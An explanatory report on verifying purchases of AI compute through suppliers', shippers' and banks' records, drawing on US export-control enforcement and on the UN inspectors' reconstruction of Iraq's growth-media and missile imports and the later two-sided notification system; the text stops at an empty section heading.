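# Verifying purchases of AI compute through suppliers' records when the buyer hides the end use

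## What does verifying a purchase through the seller mean?

Verifying a purchase through the seller means finding out what a buyer has acquired without relying on the buyer's account. Inspectors compare information from the companies that made, sold and shipped the goods, the banks that moved the money and the government that allowed the export. Customs investigators, tax authorities and arms inspectors all do this in some form. It matters most when the buyer has a reason to deny or disguise the purchase, such as a state that has promised not to build a certain weapon or a company that may not lawfully receive the product it wants.

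The method works because the buyer controls only one set of the papers. The maker keeps an order, the reseller an invoice, the bank a record of the payment, and the carrier a copy of the bill of lading, which is both the contract to carry the goods and the receipt for them. These are supplier-side records, meaning records of a sale held by someone other than the final buyer. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs US controls on dual-use exports, defines many of them as "export control documents" in its *Definitions of Terms*. The term covers licences, licence applications and their supporting papers, dock receipts, bills of lading and the electronic filing that reports a shipment to the government. A buyer who wanted to erase a purchase would have to get rid of all these records. It is usually easier to make them misleading, by putting another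 company's name on the invoice and a harmless purpose on the form.

### The terms, by way of a bag of fertiliser

Suppose a farm shop sells forty bags of a fertiliser that can also be used to make explosives. The fertiliser is a dual-use input, meaning a good or service with both ordinary and restricted uses. The customer signs a form stating that the bags are for a barley field. This form is a declaration, the buyer's own statement of what it acquired, holds and uses. The farmer who finally controls the bags is the end user, and spreading the fertiliser on the barley is the end use.

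Suppose the farmer never visits the shop, and a contractor buys for several farms at once. The contractor is an intermediary between the maker and the end user. If the contractor's firm exists only to keep one customer's name off the receipt, it is a front company. If the bags go to a lock-up garage in town instead of the farm on the form, that is diversion, which means goods going to an end user, place or use other than the one stated at the sale.

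Somebody who suspects this can count the bags. The barn held ten bags, forty arrived and the farmer spread thirty, so twenty should be left. This calculation is called a material balance, and nuclear inspectors do the same with uranium, as the Department of Energy's *Material unaccounted for* explains. If only fifteen bags are there, five are unaccounted for. They may be hidden in another store, they may have been stolen, or the farmer may have miscounted.

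US export rules define an end user as the person abroad who "receives and ultimately uses" the goods, which excludes forwarding agents and intermediaries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's licence application lists the end user separately from the purchaser, who signs the contract; the intermediate consignee, who takes possession along the way as an agent for someone else; and the ultimate consignee, who receives the delivery. It is normal for one company to be purchaser, ultimate consignee and end user at once, so a front company can hide the real user by entering its own name as the end user.

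US export officers use "diversion" to mean the movement of an item to an unintended user or location, and they treat unauthorised use as a separate kind of breach. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states keep civil nuclear material out of weapons, uses a wider definition for states whose whole nuclear programme is under inspection. It defines diversion to include the removal of material from peaceful activities for weapons "or for purposes unknown" (IAEA, 2022). An inspector can therefore report that material has left its declared use without having to prove what the state did with it.

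### What the records can answer

An inspector wants to know four things, each less certain than the last: whether a purchase took place, who received the goods, where the goods are now, and what the end user does with them.

Whether a purchase took place is the easiest question to settle. A seller, a carrier and a bank have different interests and keep their books for different reasons, so if their records agree on the goods, the quantity and the date, a buyer's denial is hard to believe. A lack of records is weaker evidence that no purchase took place, because inspectors may have asked the wrong sellers, or the papers may describe the goods as something else.

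The recipient is harder to verify, because a delivery record identifies only whoever signed for the shipment, and that may be a front company. Each later resale is recorded in another firm's files, often in another country, and an AI chip may pass through a server maker and one or more resellers before anyone uses it. The inspector has to trace the goods one sale at a time and has to stop at the first firm that kept no records or refuses to share them.

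Even a correct delivery note shows only where the goods were on the day of delivery, so someone has to visit to confirm where they are now. BIS calls such a visit a post-shipment verification, one kind of end-use check. Its specialists search shipping records, licensing records and intelligence reports for risky shipments. An officer then visits the end user, checks whether the goods are there and being used properly, and recommends a rating. "Favorable" means full compliance, "unfavorable" means signs of diversion or another breach, and "unverified" means that the officer could not complete the check.

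Officers use the seller's records to work out where to look, but there are very few officers for the number of shipments. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) counted about 1.79 million exports to China and Hong Kong in fiscal year 2024, of which BIS picked 174, or roughly one in ten thousand, for a post-shipment verification. The total includes exports of every kind, so the rate for sensitive goods is presumably higher. The auditors also found that nobody had carried out 23 of the 642 verifications that BIS approved for 2020 to 2024.

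A visit can also fail. The same office's review of controls on Russia and Belarus, the *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (2026), covered 676 end-use checks from fiscal years 2022 and 2023. Officers rated 94 of them, about one in seven, as unverified. They give that rating when, for example, the end user will not cooperate, the officer cannot enter the site or nobody can find the business.

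Sellers' records are weakest on end use, because a seller generally knows only what the buyer chose to tell it. The quantity bought helps a little, since a buyer who has far more of something than the stated purpose could consume has given a false or incomplete statement. UN inspectors in Iraq reasoned this way about growth media, the nutrients in which laboratories culture bacteria. But an implausible quantity does not identify the real purpose. Quantity reveals even less about the use of AI chips, because the same number of the same chips can train a permitted model or a forbidden one. To tell these apart, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes evidence from outside sellers' records, drawn from security features inside the chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, sensors that measure power use, whistleblowing, interviews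 and intelligence work.

### What there is to count

AI compute is the physical computing capacity that developers use to train and run AI models. A developer can buy AI chips, the data-centre processors made for this work, which usually come inside servers, or rent time on chips that somebody else owns, typically a cloud company. Bought chips are shipped across a border, which leaves shipping papers, but renting moves no hardware, so the supplier's records are a customer account, a contract and a log of usage. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* warns that developers can get round any control that depends on tracing hardware shipments by renting data-centre capacity in another jurisdiction.

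The Board favors counting compute over counting models, mostly for practical reasons. Data and algorithms are easy to copy, but the most capable models need very large amounts of hardware, which inspectors can detect, measure and, if necessary, withhold. Chip production is also concentrated, with TSMC of Taiwan making about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. An inspector who wants sellers' records therefore has few companies to approach, at least at the top of the supply chain.

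Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to large-scale use, which they define as thousands of AI chips running for several months, so an inspector following them would not need to track every chip. Inspectors must check both that the declared uses of compute comply with the rules and that no large undeclared uses exist. For declared uses, an inspector can start by examining the model or data centre that the developer reported. But an inspector can visit every building on a state's list and learn nothing about a building that the state left off, so evidence from outside the declaration, such as a seller's invoice for chips that appear nowhere in it, is much more useful for finding undeclared compute.

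Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, reach a similar view by looking at hardware. They favour tracking chips and the chip supply chain over relying on finding secret data centres. They argue that covert sites may be hard to detect and that advances in distributed training (splitting one training run across several sites) will let many data centres act as one, whereas the chip supply chain is narrow enough to monitor.

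Verification through the seller should be relied on with some caution. Baker and colleagues include information from data-centre suppliers, and financial audits, among their ways of finding hidden data centres, but they class both as supplements that are less robust than their main methods.

### Export enforcement and treaty verification

Inspectors could use sellers' records to count AI compute in two settings. One is a single state's export controls, under which a government licenses or forbids the sale of its technology to certain buyers and investigates breaches. The United States already controls exports of advanced chips. GAO, the audit office of Congress, says the aim is to restrict access to semiconductors that could help China develop military systems powered by AI. The other setting is an agreement between states, in which each accepts limits on its AI development and gives the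 others, or an international body, rights to inspect. Scher and Thiergart, like Baker and colleagues, write about agreements that states have not yet made. They argue for verification because a government is unlikely to hold back its own AI programme if it cannot tell whether its rivals are doing the same.

The U.S. government can compel an American chip seller to hand over its records. The U.S. Code's *Enforcement* section lets the Secretary of Commerce obtain books and records from anyone subject to the export control statute, issue subpoenas, search and seize goods, and make arrests. If a company ignores a subpoena, a federal court can order it to comply and punish a refusal as contempt.

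BIS has less power to enforce its requests abroad. The rule on *Producing and inspecting records* requires people outside the United States to hand over, on request, any records that US export rules oblige them to keep, but it provides for subpoenas and court orders only against people inside the country. Visits also depend on cooperation, since BIS arranges them with US embassies and foreign governments, and a government can prevent a visit by not acting. According to *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items to China*, a summary by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, BIS then waits until sixty days after the request and adds the foreign company to its Unverified List. This is a public list of parties BIS could not check. If the government still refuses to cooperate, a further sixty-day process can move the company to the Entity List, which restricts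 exports to it more severely. These listings can cut the company off from future sales, but they do not get the goods inspected.

A treaty inspector, by contrast, works with consent that the inspected state has given in advance, and has no power beyond that consent. The IAEA's comprehensive agreements apply to all nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities, declared or not, while its item-specific agreements apply only to listed items. Anyone drafting an AI agreement would face the same choice, and sellers' records would be of little use under an agreement that covered only declared chips. But an agreement can give inspectors access that an export officer abroad cannot count on. Scher and Thiergart imagine inspectors entering data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure that none leave.

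The treaty inspector has no direct power over the seller. The IAEA cannot subpoena a manufacturer or arrest anyone. It learns about exports because governments report them, either voluntarily or under an obligation, and an AI inspectorate would likewise depend on the governments of the countries where chips and servers are made and sold. Possible breaches go to the IAEA's Board of Governors, and member states decide what happens next.

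The two kinds of inspector also need to prove different things. BIS checks individual export transactions, so an investigator who traces one diverted server to a forbidden buyer has a case. An inspector under a comprehensive nuclear agreement looks for undeclared material "in the State as a whole", and the IAEA claims to offer credible but not absolute assurance that there is none. For AI compute, a threshold of thousands of chips would make that task easier, because an inspector could lose track of a few hundred without much worry. It is less clear how long this would remain true. Scher and Thiergart point out that several collections of around 5,000 chips might together carry out one large training run, and conclude that inspectors may have to monitor fairly small data centres as well.

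## How did suppliers' records expose Iraq's biological weapons programme?

After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its biological and chemical weapons and its missiles with a range above 150 kilometres. Iraq had to declare what it had, and a new inspectorate, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), had to verify the declaration and supervise the destruction. Iraq falsely declared that it had no biological weapons. It claimed that ten people at a single site had done basic military research from 1986 to 1990 and written ten papers.

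Iraq's denial that it had a biological weapons programme was hard to disprove through inspections inside the country. Breweries, vaccine plants and hospital laboratories own much of the equipment that such a programme needs, so finding a fermenter did not prove that Iraq was making weapons. UNSCOM built its case largely on Iraq's purchases from abroad, especially one very large order of growth media.

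### Thirty-nine tonnes for the hospitals

UNSCOM laid out the evidence in April 1995, in the United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General on the status of the implementation* (1995). By then Iraq acknowledged that a state buying office, the Technical and Scientific Materials Import Division (TSMID), had imported nearly 39,000 kg of growth media in 1988. Iraq said TSMID had bought the media for the Ministry of Health, to be used for diagnosis in hospitals.

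Iraq had also declared that its hospitals used less than 200 kg of the media a year. The manufacturer guaranteed the media for only four to five years, so the hospitals could have used at most about 1,000 kg of the 39,000 kg order before the guarantee ran out. The stated purpose did not cover the other 38,000 kg, about 97% of the order. An error in the hospital figures could hardly explain this, since using the whole order within five years would have required 7,800 kg a year, 39 times the declared maximum.

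This plausible-need test compares the quantity that sellers delivered with the most that the stated purpose could consume while the goods are still usable. Iraq itself had provided the figure for yearly hospital consumption, so it could not easily dispute that number. The test works unusually well for hospitals because only a limited number of patients need a diagnosis, whereas demand for AI chips has no such obvious limit.

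The package sizes and types of media were also unusual for hospital use. Hospitals use tiny amounts of media at a time, and an opened package spoils quickly, so suppliers normally sell it to them in packs of 0.1 to 1 kg. TSMID's media came in drums of 25 to 100 kg, a size that suits large-scale production. TSMID had bought only a few types, and not the ones hospitals use most.

Iraq called all this a one-off mistake, but UNSCOM had information about further purchases in 1989 and 1990 and found more large packages in Iraq. Meanwhile, the Ministry of Health went on ordering small amounts through its own import office. It bought a few kilograms of two media only months after TSMID had bought 2¼ tonnes of the same two, which it would have had little reason to do if the 2¼ tonnes had belonged to it.

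UNSCOM then tried to draw up a material balance. It found about 22 tonnes of the 1988 order still in storage, which left some 17 tonnes unaccounted for. Iraq said it had sent the rest to hospitals around the country in 1989, and that rioters had destroyed all of it and the paperwork in the unrest after the Gulf War. By this account, no media had gone to any region without riots, such as Baghdad. Nor had anyone restocked the affected hospitals, although tonnes of the same media were in storage. Iraq produced documents to show that a Ministry of Health store had received the shipment. It later admitted it had "recreated" them, and claimed to have no originals left.

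### How the inspectors found the seller

Accounts differ on how UNSCOM learned what the sellers had delivered. UNSCOM's successor, the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), gave one account in *Iraq's procurement for its weapons of mass destruction programmes* (2005). In this account, inspectors identified a former supplier from the original packaging of materials they had found in Iraq. The supplier then told them which types of media Iraq had bought, and how much of each.

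The press account credits Israel. The news agency JTA, summarising a *New York Times* investigation, reports that UNSCOM's biological team had discovered TSMID by 1994 but needed more evidence to put pressure on Iraq. In December 1994 the team wrote to a few governments to ask what they knew about sales of biological materials to Baghdad. Israel replied with copies of papers documenting the sale of ten tons of growth media by the British company Oxoid.

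Both accounts may well be true. The Los Angeles Times, in *Iraq List Censored to Protect the Innocent and the Helpful*, names two sellers of the 39 tons, Oxoid and the Swiss company Fluka Chemie. (It dates the sales to 1987 and 1988, while the UN dates the imports to 1988.) The packaging could have led to one company and the Israeli papers to the other, or the papers could have confirmed a lead from a label. This is hard to check because UNMOVIC left out the suppliers' names to keep a promise of confidentiality.

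It would be useful to know, though, because inspectors can read labels wherever they have access, but they got the Israeli papers only because a government happened to have them and chose to share them.

The Iraq Inquiry, Britain's official investigation of the 2003 war, describes a thorough review that UNSCOM made in autumn 1994, before it sent the letters. UNSCOM had already tried to draw up a balance of equipment and growth media, and already suspected that a factory called Al Hakam produced biological warfare agents. Inspections and interviews had convinced it that Iraq's declarations were fundamentally wrong. JTA's report that the inspectors might have had to clear Iraq without the sales documents therefore seems too strong. The documents probably added quantities that Iraq could not dismiss.

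### From denial to admission

In March 1995 Iraq submitted a new declaration that included the same ten researchers. UNSCOM judged it too far from the truth to be worth verifying, and published the growth-media evidence on 10 April instead. Because Iraq could not account for the materials, UNSCOM concluded that there was a "high risk" that Iraq had bought them for biological weapons and had used part of them.

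The next edition of the same report, the United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General on the status of the implementation* of October 1995, describes what happened next. UNSCOM's chairman, Rolf Ekéus, travelled to Baghdad at the end of May, but Iraq refused even to meet the biological experts he had brought. On 1 July, during his next visit, Iraqi officials admitted for the first time, in a short oral presentation, that Iraq had had an offensive programme and had produced two biological warfare agents in large quantities at Al Hakam. They still denied that Iraq had put any agent into a weapon.

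In the report summing up its work, UNSCOM attributed Iraq's admission to evidence that the country had imported far more growth media than its small civilian biotechnology industry could use (circulated in Türk and van Walsum, 1999, *Letter dated 27 January 1999 from the Permanent Representatives*). The United Nations' online chronology, *UNSCOM*, goes further and calls the evidence "irrefutable". That is fair for the purchase, but the April report had claimed only a high risk that the media had been used for weapons.

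The records were probably not the only reason Iraq confessed. Iraq also badly wanted the Security Council to lift its sanctions. At the end of May the deputy prime minister, Tariq Aziz, offered to deal with the biological question in late June if UNSCOM declared the chemical and missile files closed and the prospects for lifting sanctions looked good. On 30 June he told Ekéus that UNSCOM's latest report was positive enough to go ahead. Iraq therefore timed its confession for diplomatic reasons, but the import evidence presumably explains why it had to confess, since UNSCOM would not have closed the biological file with 17 tonnes of imports unaccounted for.

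UNSCOM had published the quantities in April, and when Iraq drafted a fuller declaration in July, inspectors strongly suspected that it had adjusted its figures for production and media consumption to hide the missing tonnes. A buyer who knows what evidence inspectors hold can fit its account to that evidence. Uncertainty led Iraq to disclose more. According to UNMOVIC, Iraq knew that some suppliers had talked, but not which ones or how much they had revealed, so in many cases it volunteered the names of suppliers that the inspectors had never heard of.

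The rest came out because General Hussein Kamel Hassan, who had run Iraq's weapons programmes for long periods, defected to Jordan on 7 August 1995. Iraq blamed him for hiding information, invited Ekéus back and withdrew the biological declaration it had handed over on 4 August. On 17 August it admitted filling 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads with biological agents. Three days later an Iraqi general directed Ekéus to a farm, where a locked chicken house held boxes with over half a million pages of documents. Only about 200 of the documents concerned biology, and most of these were about research.

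The purchase records led Iraq to admit producing biological agents, but it took a defector to get Iraq to admit putting them in weapons. This is roughly what one would expect, because foreign companies had sold Iraq the growth media but Iraq had made the bombs itself, so no foreign supplier had sales records for filled bombs.

### How Iraq bought abroad

The growth media were a small part of a large purchasing effort. UNMOVIC counted more than 200 foreign suppliers that provided major items for Iraq's chemical, biological and missile programmes between the mid-1970s and 1990. About 80 branches of foreign banks took part in the transactions, and dozens of shipping companies helped deliver the goods.

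At first Iraq bought openly. It opened accounts at two Iraqi banks and matching accounts abroad, signed contracts with suppliers and left the shipping to them. No international rules yet covered the export of dual-use chemical and biological goods. In 1984, UN investigators found that chemical weapons were being used in the Iran-Iraq war, and several governments began to require export licences for the chemicals involved. From 1985, some of them coordinated their rules in what became the Australia Group.

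Iraq adapted by placing orders in other organisations' names. Its state organisation for oil refineries handled contracts for the chemical weapons programme so that the orders would look like oil-industry business. TSMID was also a front, buying for the Technical Research Centre, which housed the biological weapons programme. Its name on an order for hospital supplies was therefore suspicious. The ministries of agriculture, oil and health bought some of the laboratory equipment.

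Iraq used a longer supply chain for goods that no supplier would knowingly sell to it. In third countries where they had offices, brokers obtained end-user certificates, which are signed statements of who will use the goods. A foreign trading company then bought the goods from the maker on the broker's behalf. Freight companies moved them through several ports to a country next to Iraq, and an Iraqi shipping company brought them over the border. Iraq obtained more than 1,000 tonnes of ingredients for chemical weapons this way. One false certificate covered several hundred tonnes of one key chemical.

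A certificate could also correctly name Iraq as the buyer but misstate who would install the equipment and where. When Iraq bought a fermenter for Al Hakam, which it passed off as an animal-feed factory, it told the supplier that another organisation would install the machine at another site.

UNMOVIC's longer account, *Iraq's Procurement Activities*, adds that in many cases the suppliers did not know the end use of what they sold. It also reports that Iraq tried to buy whole companies abroad when it could not import their technology.

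Iraq's efforts to disguise its purchases created more records. Each additional broker meant another contract, each stop on the route another set of shipping documents, and each stage of payment another foreign bank account. UNMOVIC writes of "multiple fingerprints" in Iraq, in the suppliers' countries and in the countries the goods passed through. Where a broker would accept cash, Iraqi officials abroad paid in cash to avoid leaving a paper trail.

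An audit of sales could not have detected one way Iraq obtained equipment for its biological weapons programme. By the late 1980s export controls made it difficult for Iraq to import production equipment for these weapons, and one exporting country refused a licence for a large fermenter. Iraq then took most of the equipment from civilian facilities that had bought it earlier for legitimate work. The sellers' records for these machines were accurate and named real end users, because Iraq changed the use only after the sale.

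### Where the inspectors looked for records

UNMOVIC lists eight sources from which UN inspectors pieced together Iraq's purchases.

| Source | What the inspectors got from it | Did it depend on Iraq? |
|---|---|---|
| Governments of supplier countries | Sales data for testing whether Iraq's declarations were complete; the main source at the beginning | No |
| The suppliers themselves | Types and quantities, and any special adaptations that Iraq had asked for | No |
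| Information that governments had collected themselves | Contacts between Iraqi agencies, middlemen and sellers | No |
| Iraq's declarations | Purchases and suppliers, some of them new to the inspectors | Yes |
| Inspections of sites | Brands, serial numbers, labels and markings on crates, often with a code for the end user | Yes |
| Searches for documents in ministries and companies | Tenders, specifications, orders and shipping papers | Yes |
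| Inspections of bank branches in Iraq | Codes on accounts, contracts and letters of credit that identified the organisation paying | Yes |
| Interviews | Recollections of staff, from senior managers to truck drivers | Yes |

Five of the eight sources depended on access to Iraq or on Iraq's own statements, so the UN did not run the investigation through suppliers alone. The sources were most useful together. In UNMOVIC's account of the growth media, a label found in Iraq identified a foreign company, the company provided quantities, and inspectors took those figures back to Baghdad and asked where the media had gone. Ewen Buchanan of the UN's inspection office told the Los Angeles Times that teams would ask suppliers what they had sold and to whom, then cross-check the answers, which often exposed a middleman or a front company.

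Suppliers could also tell inspectors about orders that had fallen through. One company confirmed that TSMID had tried to order particular strains of a dangerous bacterium, which Iraq flatly denied. Another potential supplier had information that Iraq had ordered a special air-filtration system for the laboratories at Al Hakam. Iraq denied this too, and when inspectors asked for the building's ventilation plan, it said that page was lost. A failed order is evidence of what the buyer wanted, even though it adds nothing to a material balance.

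Bank papers were harder to use. In 1994 Iraq gave UNSCOM a handwritten list of the letters of credit for its chemical weapons programme. A letter of credit is a bank's promise to pay a seller who presents the right documents. According to CBW Events, a chronology of chemical and biological weapons, UNSCOM called the list a major breakthrough, and Iraq claimed that it covered every purchase. But the descriptions of the goods were sometimes too general for inspectors to tell what Iraq had paid for. The list was also incomplete. In October 1995 the United Nations reported that documents UNSCOM had obtained that year revealed at least $100 million of undeclared purchases by Iraq's main chemical weapons establishment.

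### Missiles and chemical equipment

The method worked best on missiles. Iraq had imported 819 long-range missiles of the Scud type, all from one supplier as far as UNSCOM could tell. The supplier gave UNSCOM its delivery figures and the serial numbers of engines and other components. UNSCOM's report, as Türk and van Walsum circulated it, sets out the resulting material balance:

| What happened to the missiles | Number |
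|---|---|
| Used before 1980, for example in training | 8 |
| Fired in the war with Iran | 516 |
| Used in tests | 69 |
| Fired in the Gulf War | 93 |
| Destroyed under UNSCOM's supervision | 48 |
| Destroyed by Iraq in secret in 1991 | 85 |
| Total | 819 |

The supplier's data established the total number of missiles and made it possible to identify wreckage. UNSCOM relied heavily on Iraqi documents to determine what had happened to the missiles, though independent sources confirmed many of the firings. To check the 85 that Iraq said it had destroyed in secret, inspectors dug up the remains and identified engines from 83 of them. In November 1997 UNSCOM's members said they were satisfied that they had effectively accounted for 817 of the 819 missiles.

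UNSCOM never verified what seven other missiles were or whether Iraq had destroyed them. An Iraqi inventory listed them as home-made, so there was no foreign supplier to ask for serial numbers, and inspectors found no wreckage. Iraq had already exploited this lack of supplier records. In 1992 it declared that it had secretly destroyed 89 imported missiles, six more than the number UNSCOM later established, to hide that it was making its own engines.

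In the chemical field, suppliers' data were specific enough for inspectors to identify dozens of pieces of process equipment that Iraq had not declared. But many suppliers never answered. By 1999 UNSCOM still could not verify the purchase of several thousand tonnes of chemicals, including several hundred tonnes of essential ingredients for a nerve agent, or check the last equipment contracts, from 1988 and 1989. UNSCOM believed it had gone as far as it could without the suppliers' full cooperation.

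### What the missing media could prove

Growth media are much harder to account for than missiles because they have no serial numbers, and laboratories use them up without leaving anything like a missile engine for inspectors to dig up. UNSCOM could show that Iraq had bought the media and that its hospitals did not need most of them, but the sellers' records could not show what Iraq had done with them.

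Hoarding was another possible explanation for such a large order. UNMOVIC found that Iraq deliberately bought more of some dual-use goods than it needed because it expected export controls to tighten. A hoarder would fail the plausible-need test even without a weapons programme. Hoarding is a poor explanation for buying 195 years' supply of a product guaranteed for at most five years, but it would be quite a good one for large orders of durable goods, such as machine tools, or of AI chips ahead of an export ban.

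Secrecy does not prove a forbidden use either. Between 1999 and 2002, when no inspectors were in the country, Iraq bought biological research equipment and corrosion-resistant chemical equipment outside the import-notification system the UN set up in 1996. UNMOVIC reports that Iraq used these goods for permitted purposes. Iraq also failed to declare at least 380 engines that it imported in the same years, in breach of the UN's rules, for a missile that UNMOVIC later ruled illegal.

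The inference about the growth media held up because the drums, the repeat orders, the forged documents and the Al Hakam plant all supported it. Iraq had built Al Hakam in great secrecy and with safety features that an animal-feed plant does not need. Iraq's admission then confirmed the inference. But this is only one case, and it became famous because the suspicion was correct, so we can infer little from it about how often the same reasoning would implicate an innocent buyer.

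Iraq's admission explained why it had wanted the media, but 17 tonnes were still missing. Iraq might have used them to produce agents, lost them, destroyed them in 1991 or hidden them. The missing amount was also uncertain. The Trench's *Biological weapon monitoring in Iraq* puts Iraq's total imports before 1991 at 42 tonnes. Since the amount found was the same 22 tonnes, 20 tonnes would be missing by that count.

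UNSCOM never fully accounted for Iraq's growth media. In July 1998 a team of international experts concluded that it could not verify how much media Iraq had acquired, used, lost or destroyed. In the report that Türk and van Walsum circulated, UNSCOM had "little or no confidence" in Iraq's figures for media and declined to present a material balance for biology because it had no firm basis for either side of the calculation. Iraq was largely to blame. It claimed to have eliminated the programme in 1991, without inspectors present, and to have destroyed the records as well. If that was true, Iraq had destroyed the evidence that would have cleared it, and inspectors years later could not tell from the accounts whether the missing media had been secretly destroyed or secretly stored.

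In August 1998 Iraq demanded that UNSCOM either show that Iraq still had forbidden items or declare that Iraq had complied. UNSCOM refused. The Security Council's resolutions required Iraq to disclose, and Iraq controlled the most important information. UNSCOM's position was reasonable as a rule for deciding whether to lift sanctions. Iraq's failure to show that it had destroyed the media counted against its compliance, but it was poor evidence that Iraq still had the media, because Iraq had also burnt its files.

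In December 2002, three months before the invasion of Iraq, the Los Angeles Times reported that the 39 tons of bacterial growth media could have produced enough bacteria to kill everyone in the world many times over, and that Iraq still had not accounted for the remaining media. The calculation covered the whole order, including the 22 tonnes that inspectors had found years earlier, and UNSCOM's 1999 report recorded the destruction of large quantities of media. Any media left from the rest of the order was at least nine years past the manufacturer's guarantee, although that does not prove it had spoiled.

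After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, a US-led team, searched the country and found no stocks of biological weapons. It judged that Iraq had apparently destroyed its undeclared stocks in 1991 and 1992, but could not document that the destruction was complete.

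## How do permanent systems compare sellers' and buyers' reports?

UNSCOM reconstructed Iraq's purchases years later from whatever sellers and governments chose to share. In 1996, the Security Council approved a system of two-sided notification for Iraq's future purchases, in which the seller's side and the buyer's side would each report a sale as it happened so that an inspectorate could compare the reports. The IAEA and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which verifies the global ban on chemical weapons, run looser versions that cover trade among most states.

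### The Iraqi system

The Council set up the Iraqi system through resolution 1051 of 27 March 1996, whose text appears in the Congressional Research Service's *Iraq-Kuwait* (2003). The detailed rules, set out in the UN Security Council's *Letter dated 7 December 1995 from the Chairman* (1995), covered goods that could help Iraq make nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or long-range missiles. Sanctions still blocked most of this trade, and the Council wanted the system in place before it relaxed them.

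The letter and the United Nations' *Sanctions Committee Agrees on Export/Import Mechanism for Iraq* (1995) set out the steps for each sale:

1. Before shipment, Iraq notified the inspectors that it meant to import an item. It named the supplier, the goods, the end user and the expected date. A joint unit of UNSCOM and the IAEA in New York gave the transaction a number, which Iraq had to pass on to the supplier.
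2. The supplier's government, also before shipment, sent the joint unit its own notice of the sale on a separate form.
3. The same government then confirmed the export and gave the mode of transport, the port of entry and the site where the goods were going.
4. When the goods arrived, Iraq filed a similar declaration.
5. Inspectors could then visit the site to check the goods and their actual use.

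The transaction number mattered because a seller and a buyer may honestly describe the same machine in different words. Without it, a clerk comparing their forms could count one sale twice or treat two separate sales as the same one.

Notifications were meant to let inspectors know what was coming and where it was going, not to request permission. Each government decided for itself whether its exporters needed a licence, although Iraq needed approval from the Council's Sanctions Committee while sanctions applied to the goods.

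Iraq had to report everything in the monitoring plans, including items described only in general terms, while supplier governments had to report only the items that the plans named specifically. A purchase that only Iraq reported could therefore be innocent, because the seller's government might have had no duty to report it. A purchase that only the seller's government reported was more serious. If inspectors found an item in Iraq that Iraq should have reported but had not, the rules created a "strong presumption" that Iraq had bought it for a forbidden purpose, and the inspectors could have it destroyed or removed.

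This rule required Iraq, as the buyer, to explain its purchases, so inspectors did not have to prove what it intended. The rule was harsh, because a purchasing clerk's carelessness could cause a legitimate machine to be treated as a suspected weapons purchase. But Iraq could easily avoid the presumption by filling in the form.

Inspectors could also compare the notices with Iraq's declarations. Twice a year, Iraq had to declare the activities, facilities, materials and equipment that it might use for forbidden purposes. If both sides had notified the sale of a fermenter in March, for example, the fermenter should have appeared in the July declaration, at the site named on the forms. UNMOVIC writes that this comparison made "real-time verification" possible. That seems a little overstated, since the declarations came only every six months, but the comparison was much faster than reconstructing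 purchases from 1988 in 1995.

The notices also let inspectors tag equipment as it entered the country and learn of new facilities from unfamiliar delivery addresses. Supplier governments also had to pass on what they knew of attempts to buy prohibited items, which could reveal a forbidden project even when no sale followed. The joint unit could add up the quantities in the notices and look for imports out of proportion to Iraq's permitted needs. UNSCOM had applied this plausible-need test to the growth media, and it now became routine. If the unit found any such imports, the inspectors would first call on Iraq to stop ordering the item, and the unit would then recommend that all states sign no new contracts to supply it.

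Inspectors could check the forms against Iraq's records and the goods themselves. Iraq had to keep the contracts, shipping documents and letters of credit for every notifiable import at the point of entry and at its National Monitoring Directorate, the office that dealt with the inspectors. Copies had to travel with the goods to their final site. Inspectors could check goods at the border, at warehouses and at the end user's premises, and could search anywhere else in Iraq without notice if they suspected an unreported import.

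### A British licence for growth media

One British export licence shows what the forms could and could not establish. According to Hansard (1998), the official record of Parliament, the trade minister, Margaret Beckett, gave Parliament a list of licences to export growth media to Iraq in March 1998. Her department had issued eight since May 1997, most for small amounts, such as 10 kg for a World Health Organization tuberculosis project. But one licence, issued on 21 July 1997, allowed the export of 1,670.7 kg, about 93% of all the media that the eight licences measured by weight.

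The consignee was the Iraqi State Company for Marketing Drugs and Medical Appliances, and the stated end use was in hospital laboratories. Iraq was buying under the Oil-for-Food programme, which let it sell oil to pay for humanitarian supplies. The Sanctions Committee had authorised the export, and Britain had notified both the committee and the joint unit. The inspectors therefore had the quantity, consignee and stated purpose from the seller's government. They could compare these with Iraq's notice and, after delivery, with what they found in the State Company's stores and the hospitals.

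An analyst would have noticed the size of the order. At the rate of consumption Iraq had earlier declared for its hospitals, the order would have lasted more than eight years, well past the guarantee on the media Iraq bought in 1988, so on those figures it fails the plausible-need test.

That does not make it a weapons purchase. Hospitals may have needed to restock after years of sanctions, the old consumption figure may have been too low, and the licence may have allowed for several deliveries. Unlike the purchases of 1988, the sale had also gone through a UN committee. Inspectors knew about it beforehand, so they could ask the hospitals how much they needed and then check how much arrived.

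The July licence expired before anyone exported the goods, and Britain issued a new one in December with the same coverage and end use. An analyst who treated each licence as a delivery would have recorded 3,341.4 kg instead of 1,670.7 kg, and might then have accused Iraq of hiding half of it. The Iraqi system guarded against this by asking the supplier's government for a second report once the goods had left. A licence shows only the most that a seller may ship, so inspectors also need a record of the shipment to know what the buyer received.

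### Inspection on the ground

The system took effect for Iraq in the spring of 1996 and for other states that autumn. By October 1997, UNSCOM and the IAEA had received notice of about 75 transactions (UNSCOM 1997). The export and import group in Baghdad had carried out more inspections than that in the previous six months alone, about 130, including some at points of entry.

Sanctions made this level of inspection possible by limiting the number of sales. In April 1998, after about 50 more notifications in six months, UNSCOM (1998) warned that it would need significantly more resources to carry out its procedures in full. It expected the problem to get worse if the Council relaxed the sanctions. The system could barely handle about a hundred sales a year, so it would not have been able to handle an industrial country's normal trade.

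The results were fairly good while inspectors were in Iraq. UNMOVIC found no evidence that Iraq had tried to use any of its declared imports for forbidden programmes between 1996 and 1998. However, this finding covers only declared imports, and a buyer would be unlikely to declare an import it wanted to hide.

### What the system missed

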